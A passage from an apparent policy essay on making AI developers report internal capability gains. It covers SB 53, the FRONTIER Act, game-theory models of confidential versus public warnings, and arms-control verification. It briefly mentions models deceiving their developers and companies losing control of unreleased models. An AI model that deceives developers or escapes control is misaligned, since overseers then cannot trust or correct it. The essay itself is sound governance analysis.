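| Governance | Which uses are forbidden; who has access | Small | Embarrassment; companies may avoid looking for problems they would have to disclose |

Disclosing capabilities and usage would hurt a company's competitive position most, and would also reveal the most about hidden progress. A company could describe its safety measures and governance in detail without helping rivals much, but outsiders would still not know how far its models had advanced.

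Charnock and colleagues think companies can avoid most of these drawbacks by publishing only general summaries and giving the details to regulators or trusted evaluators. They suggest a new report every 90 days, or sooner if a company's internal use changes significantly. If a developer will answer only a few questions, Charnock and colleagues would include one about how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public models. Even a brief answer, such as that a new model is much better at finding software flaws, would reveal more about capability gains than anything SB 53 clearly requires.

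They admit that regulators would struggle to verify the reports, but argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. This seems optimistic, because a false report is risky only if someone discovers the truth, and METR needed Anthropic's unpublished data to judge that the company's August report understated its acceleration. A developer can also mislead without writing anything false, by describing a large advance in vague terms.

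### What the rules miss

The revenue threshold exempts some of the most secretive developers. A company that keeps all its models internal may have no revenue from them, so it could spend billions on research without having to send California a quarterly summary. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars before it had a product. The July FRONTIER Act has a lower revenue threshold of $50 million, combined with $1 billion in spending, but it would still exempt a company that sold nothing.

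A developer can also stay below the threshold for computing power by using better training methods. Suppose such methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. If a model takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take 0.75 × 10²⁶ in two years. That is below California's threshold, so the state would not count the new model as a frontier model. This matters less for the leading developers, whose best models probably use far more computation than the threshold.

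Even a company well above both thresholds has no clear duty in California to report a sudden gain. SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But an internal model can become much better at AI research overnight without causing an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the state laws mostly define incidents by actual harm, although they also cover some cases of a model deceiving its developer. In California, the theft of an internal model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, whereas the July FRONTIER Act would count the theft itself.

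A capability gain might appear in the next quarterly summary, but only if the developer has assessed its risks and thinks it matters for catastrophic risk. The developer's published safety framework must explain how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company. A small team could therefore use a new model for some time before the company considered that use extensive.

The hardest of these gaps to close is that SB 53 doesn't require anyone outside the company to verify what it reports. The Office of Emergency Services mainly handles disasters and has far more experience with wildfires and earthquakes than with AI research. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups complained that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for mandatory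 independent audits. In early December, Hashim and colleagues reported that a White House body called the SI Force had given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

Auditors and regulators also need money and technical staff. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique of the July bill, points out that an earlier draft of federal AI legislation had authorised $100 million a year for CAISI and special powers to hire experts. The July bill gave most of the work to a new under secretary and included no such funding or hiring powers.

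Without inspectors, a state may depend on employees to say when a summary is misleading. SB 53 protects safety staff who report violations of the law or serious dangers to the public. It offers much less protection to a researcher who knows that an internal model is a large advance but doesn't think it is dangerous, since the developer may not be breaking the law by keeping quiet about it.

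## Would confidential reporting weaken the incentive to hide?

A *confidential disclosure* is a report to a regulator or evaluator that rivals and the public do not see. A developer that stays silent mainly because it fears its rivals should be more willing to report an advance this way. California already keeps developers' risk summaries secret, but nobody seems to have measured whether secrecy makes developers more candid in them. The best guide for now is Ding's model, in which a lab decides whether to warn others about a danger it has found.

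### A warning that rivals can read

In Ding's model, lab A tests its system and may find proof of a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into widely used software. If A publishes a warning, the software's maintainers can patch it. Although the warning contains no test scores or methods, lab B takes it as a sign that A has advanced, because advanced labs find dangers more often than other labs do. B may then respond by pursuing A.

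In Ding's numerical example, A has a 20% chance of finding a danger, and 70% of the labs that find one are advanced. After a warning, B gains from pursuit only if it thinks A is at least 60% likely to be advanced. A danger makes hurrying riskier for B too, so if B knew there was none, 30% would be enough. Pursuit lowers A's payoff by 3 units if A is advanced and by 1 if it isn't. A warning is worth 4 to A, and preparing it lowers A's payoff by between 0 and 12, with every amount in that range equally likely.

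If B never pursued, advanced labs and others would warn at the same rate, so 70% of warnings would come from advanced labs and B would want to pursue. If B always pursued, advanced labs would warn so rarely that only 44% of warnings would come from them, and B would do better to stay on schedule. In equilibrium, B pursues after 61% of warnings, advanced labs report 18% of the dangers they find, and other labs report 28%. Advanced labs then send 60% of warnings, the share at which B is indifferent between pursuing and staying on schedule.

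Rivals usually learn more than this from real warnings. Anthropic published test results along with its warning about Claude Mythos Preview, so its rivals didn't have to infer its progress from the warning alone.

### Why rewards for warnings can backfire

Of the 4 units A gains from a warning, only 0.75 comes from reducing the risk of an accident that would also hurt A. The other 3.25 is an outside reward, which could be a subsidy or good publicity. The table shows what happens in Ding's example as that reward changes.

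| Outside reward | Dangers that advanced labs report | Dangers that other labs report | Warnings that lead to pursuit | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 5% | 11% | −0.020 |
| 1.725 | 11% | 18% | 38% | −0.039 |
| 3.25 | 18% | 28% | 61% | −0.024 |
| 6.25 | 33% | 50% | 100% | +0.077 |

A warning lowers the risk of an accident by 3 percentage points because people patch their software, but if the warning leads to pursuit, the pursuit raises the risk by 4. Warnings therefore reduce the risk overall only if fewer than 75% of them lead to pursuit. A lab that gets no outside reward will warn only if patching lowers its own risk by more than pursuit raises it, so its warnings make everyone safer. A lab that gets a large enough reward will warn even when the warning makes an accident more likely.

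A government might not notice the change. In every row, advanced labs send 60% or 61% of the warnings, and every warning is accurate. An official who checked only the number and quality of warnings would think the largest reward was working best.

Bobtcheff and colleagues also find that a moderate reward for disclosure works best, but for a different reason. In their race, firms learn from each other's failures, so disclosing a failure gives the rival an advantage. Neither firm discloses if the reward is small, and both do if it is large. A moderate reward makes it most likely that only one does, which leaves the firms unequal, and unequal firms waste less of the project's value in competing for it.

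### Adding a confidential channel

Ding then lets A report the danger to defenders without B seeing. A confidential report reaches fewer defenders than a public warning, so it reduces accident risk by 2 points instead of 3, but A still gets the same outside reward of 3.25. With this option available, 8% of public warnings lead to pursuit, down from 61%.

The fall is so large because a confidential report is worth only 0.25 less to A than a public warning. An advanced lab loses 3 units if B pursues, so it prefers to report confidentially whenever the chance of pursuit is above 0.25/3, or about 8%. If B pursued more often than that, every advanced lab would report confidentially, and B would be pursuing labs that weren't worth catching up with.

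Advanced labs now report 31% of the dangers they find and other labs 33%. Accident risk falls by 0.159 percentage points instead of 0.024, more than six times as much. Confidential reports account for less than a fifth of that fall, and most of it comes from public warnings, which are now more common and seldom provoke B.

The improvement is still small compared with the total risk. In the example, the chance of an accident is 3.6% without any warnings and about 3.4% with both channels.

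It also depends on confidential reports earning the same reward as public ones. If the reward is publicity, a confidential report can't earn it and would be worth only 0.5 to A. According to Ding's formulas, no lab would then send one, so pursuit would stay at 61%. To get labs to use the channel, a government would have to offer them something else, such as legal protection.

The channel in Ding's model is voluntary, which limits its effect. Even with both channels, labs keep quiet about 68% of the dangers they find, because the benefit of a report doesn't justify preparing it. A lab that makes a large advance without finding a danger has nothing to report.

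### Making reports compulsory

Under a legal duty to report, labs can't choose to withhold. The next table extends Ding's example to mandatory reporting, assuming that labs obey and test as much as before. The first two rows use his results, and the other three are calculations from his numbers.

| Rule | Dangers reported | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary public warnings | 21% | −0.02 |
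| Voluntary public warnings and confidential reports | 32% | −0.16 |
| Compulsory publication | 100% | +0.20 |
| Compulsory confidential reports, no leaks | 100% | −0.40 |
| Compulsory confidential reports, 30% of which leak | 100% | −0.16 |

Compulsory publication does worst. Advanced labs can no longer stay silent, so 70% of the warnings come from them, and B pursues every time. Compulsory confidential reporting does best if nothing leaks, because defenders hear about every danger without B hearing about any. But B pursues whenever a report leaks. If 30% of reports leak, compulsory confidential reporting does no better than the voluntary channels, and if half leak, it does no good.

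B can also learn from what the regulator does. In the earlier example, B thought there was a 40% chance that A had advanced, and would pursue if that rose above 50%. Suppose inspectors make unscheduled visits to 60% of labs that report an advance and 20% of the others. If B sees inspectors arrive at A, its estimate rises to 67% and it pursues. B would learn nothing from visits on a fixed schedule. But officials can't disguise every action. When the White House asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6, rivals could infer that officials had seen something worrying.

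Even if reports are kept from rivals, a developer that expects a report to lead to a delay has a reason to hide its advance from the regulator. Kocourek finds that firms do better when they can choose whether to announce, which suggests that developers would resist a duty to report publicly more strongly than a confidential one, which leaves them that choice. A confidential duty might even lead a developer to say less in public, since nobody could accuse it of hiding a danger from the government once it had reported.

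### Can a regulator keep a secret?

Some of the best evidence that confidentiality encourages reporting comes from nuclear inspections. Governments often have intelligence about another country's secret nuclear work but don't share it because they fear exposing their spies or satellites. In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Carnegie and Carson (2019) studied all known cases of nuclear proliferation and found that when the International Atomic Energy Agency became better at protecting intelligence, member states shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. Their later book, *Secrets in Global Governance*, extends the argument to commercially sensitive information.

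These governments were mostly informing on others, whereas an AI developer would be reporting on itself. The evidence therefore applies more directly to a company that suspects a rival of breaking the rules, or to an intelligence service that has learned of a hidden model abroad. Carnegie and Carson also note that secrecy gives the states that supply intelligence some subtle influence over the agency. An AI company could likewise report its suspicions about a competitor in the hope of getting it inspected.

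Bank supervision is a closer match, since banks have to show examiners their own records. American examiners keep their ratings of individual banks confidential, partly because a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. But confidential supervisory documents have leaked. In 2015 Goldman Sachs agreed to pay New York's financial regulator $50 million after an employee obtained some from a contact at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where the employee had previously worked. An AI regulator would also risk leaks, because it would have to hire people from the companies it supervised and would often lose them to those companies later.

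Nobody can count unnoticed leaks, but if 30% of bank examination reports leaked, it would be hard to miss. If an AI regulator kept reports as secure as bank examiners do, leaks alone probably wouldn't cancel the benefits of a confidential reporting duty in Ding's example. But there are far fewer leading AI developers than banks, and a single leaked report could reveal the most important advance of the year.

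Governments can also end confidentiality. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve published its confidential examination records on the bank. The FDA also released the device reports that Kao and Cunningham studied, which had been confidential. A developer deciding how frank to be therefore has to consider that a future government might publish its reports despite the present government's promise.

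### What a duty does to testing

A lab can't report a danger it hasn't looked for. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) shows that a duty to publish can discourage firms from testing their products and sometimes leaves the public worse off.

For example, suppose a firm earns 100 if customers know its product is safe, 36 if they know it is dangerous, and 64 if nobody knows. Safe and dangerous products are equally common, and a test costs 10. If the firm tests and must publish the result, it earns an average of 68 before paying for the test. That is only 4 more than it would earn without testing, so it doesn't test.

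Without the duty, a firm can publish a good result and hide a bad one. If customers assumed that silent firms hadn't tested, a firm that tested would earn 82 on average, 18 more than one that didn't. Every firm therefore tests, and the safe ones publish. Customers can then infer that the silent firms are dangerous, whereas they would learn nothing under the duty.

The example is extreme because every firm faces the same cost. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, costs vary, so some silent firms haven't tested, and firms with bad results can hide among them. Either rule can then be better for the public. Ding cites a 2026 paper by Friehe and Schulte on how the two rules affect testing, and warns that compulsory reporting may change which tests labs run.

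Confidential reporting should discourage testing less than publication does, because customers never see the result. But the lab still has to consider how the regulator will respond. If a bad result would probably delay a launch by three months, managers may postpone a borderline test.

The effect is likely to be weaker for capability gains than for dangers. Developers constantly measure how well their models write code or prove theorems, because they need those results to build the next model. They have much less commercial reason to find out whether a model could help somebody make a weapon. *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains* (Wong, Yang and Zhukov, 2024) reaches a related result about firms that don't know what harm their suppliers do. The market gets the most information when these firms can investigate unobserved and choose what to disclose, because this encourages them to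 look.

A government can avoid the problem by requiring the tests as well as the reports, if it knows which tests to require. Polinsky and Shavell point out that American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic. A fixed list of AI tests would probably have larger gaps, since each new model may be dangerous in ways officials didn't foresee when they wrote the list. Government evaluators inside the companies, as the draft SAFE AI Act proposes, could choose new tests as they went along.

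Making firms pay for the harm they cause could also encourage testing. But Friehe and Schulte (*Uncertain product risk, information acquisition, and product liability*) find that a firm may investigate too little when it isn't liable for all of the harm. A developer could go bankrupt long before it had paid for a catastrophe, so in practice it would not be fully liable.

### Telling rivals that everyone has kept to the limits

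A confidential reporting duty is less useful to companies or countries that want to slow down together. Each needs to find out if another has sped up, and pacing breaks down if that takes longer than the critical lag. If a regulator learns of a breach but tells nobody, the others don't find out any sooner.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates how the time available to respond to cheating shrinks during a pause. In his example, two countries pause AI development when one is six months behind the other. At the start, the country behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six months. After about 19 months, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months. Gan's numbers describe a scenario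 and aren't estimates, but the time to respond would shrink in any pause during which computing power kept growing.

Waiting for quarterly reports would use up much of that window. Suppose that two years into the pause, the trailing country starts cheating the day after it files a report. The next report is three months away, and officials take another month to check it and raise the alarm. The leading country then has less than two months to respond.

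A regulator could perhaps give rivals the assurance they need by publishing only that each company had kept to an agreed limit. An inspector with access to every training record could vouch that a developer had stayed within the limit, which the developer can't prove by itself.

Even if a regulator discloses only whether a company's best internal model is under a limit, rivals learn something. Suppose a rival thinks the model could be anywhere from 60 to 140 on some scale, and the limit is 100. A certificate that the model is under the limit lowers the rival's average estimate from 100 to 80, which should reassure it. If the regulator refuses a certificate, the estimate rises to 120, and a late certificate might be almost as alarming. The regulator would therefore have to issue certificates on fixed dates. It would also have to use only one limit, since a series of limits would gradually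 reveal each company's position.

The regulator could reveal less by issuing one certificate for the whole industry. Suppose there are five companies, each with a 10% chance of breaking the limit. A company that complied and saw no certificate would think each of the other four had a 29% chance of being at fault. It would know that at least one of them had broken the limit but not which, so it couldn't confront the violator and might abandon its own restraint.

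Official verdicts can also lead companies to say less. *When Public Signals Backfire* (Chen and Jin, 2026) reports a laboratory experiment in which participants decided whether to disclose what they knew after everyone had seen a public signal about it. They disclosed less when the signal was more favourable, because others then interpreted their silence more favourably. Those others could end up knowing less than they would have without the signal, and the loss was largest when the signal was moderately informative, as a pass-or-fail certificate could well be.

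### Inspections that reveal too much

An inspector has to see enough to be sure of a verdict before issuing it, but an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting country how to win a war. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this tradeoff is the main reason countries seldom agree to limit their weapons.

This can rule out every agreement. Suppose one of two countries gains 30 by cheating undetected and loses 20 if caught. Inspections must then catch at least 60% of cheating to deter it. If inspections that thorough would expose military secrets worth 15 to the country, and the agreement is worth only 10, the country will refuse them. It would accept weaker inspections, but those would be useless to the other country because they wouldn't deter cheating.

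Coe and Vaynman find this conflict in three periods that together account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections even though it had nothing to hide, because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have revealed its military weaknesses, but the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could count without permission. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each superpower could monitor for itself.

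The conflict is milder when a government inspects its own companies, which aren't preparing to fight it and would mainly worry about leaks to competitors. But the conflict could be severe between the United States and China, because the same data centre might train a commercial model and analyse military intelligence on the same day.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to limits on large training runs. Daley thinks inspectors should collect data in a form that separates compliance from everything else, and that the inspected side should be able to check what the inspectors kept. For example, special hardware might confirm that a run stayed below the limit without revealing how the developer trained the model. Daley says it is still conjecture whether this would work against a hostile state. Over time, even simple confirmations could show how often a lab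 runs experiments, especially if a rival combined them with satellite images, power use and job advertisements. Better AI would help inspectors catch cheating, but also help them work out secrets from harmless-looking data.

Better technology also can't settle how much certainty is enough. Daley recounts that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

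### The case for telling the public

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (AI Futures Project, April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, argues for much more openness than any of these schemes would provide. By AGI he means AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He expects that a company which built it would keep it secret for months while using it to build something stronger, and that only a few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether it could be trusted.

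Telling the government in confidence wouldn't reassure Kokotajlo. He predicts that company leaders would bring in the White House anyway, because a president who already knew the secret would treat a whistleblower as a traitor. The public would still know nothing, and a tiny group would decide which safety concerns to take seriously. Even if the AI did what its makers wanted, that group could use it to seize power. A confidential report to a regulator is somewhat safer than a secret shared with the president, but only while the regulator stays independent.

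Kokotajlo used to believe that announcing milestones would make rivals race harder. He now thinks they will race about as hard as they can whatever they hear, and that China will find out in any case. He points out that during the Second World War, the Manhattan Project kept its work on the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

He wants companies to publish their internal models' best scores once they pass certain thresholds, along with their reasons for thinking the models are safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model in internal use, and let employees criticise the safety case in public without asking permission. Companies would keep the weights secret. He estimates that this would put 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower into checking the models, and accepts that some dangerous people would learn about new capabilities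 sooner.

This argument is weaker for other American companies. They probably don't spy on each other as well as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so publication could tell them a lot they didn't know. Internal scores would show them which kinds of research were working and help them persuade investors to fund a response. OpenAI started work on the Millennium problems the day it heard a rumour, which suggests that rivals aren't already doing everything they can. However, OpenAI may have moved its agents from other work without speeding up overall.

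Kokotajlo's supporters can reply that people in the industry mostly know what is going on, while the public and most politicians don't. These outsiders can dismiss a rumour as hype, but would find it harder to dismiss published scores. Publication could still make developers race more carelessly, but mainly if the leader would have used a longer lead to work on safety.

Giving outside researchers access to a model is riskier than publishing its scores, because a competitor could use the model's answers for distillation. If 10,000 researchers had access, at least one would probably pass some answers on. Companies could limit the damage by capping how many questions each researcher can ask and checking a sample of the answers. A company that considered access too dangerous even with these limits could still publish its scores.
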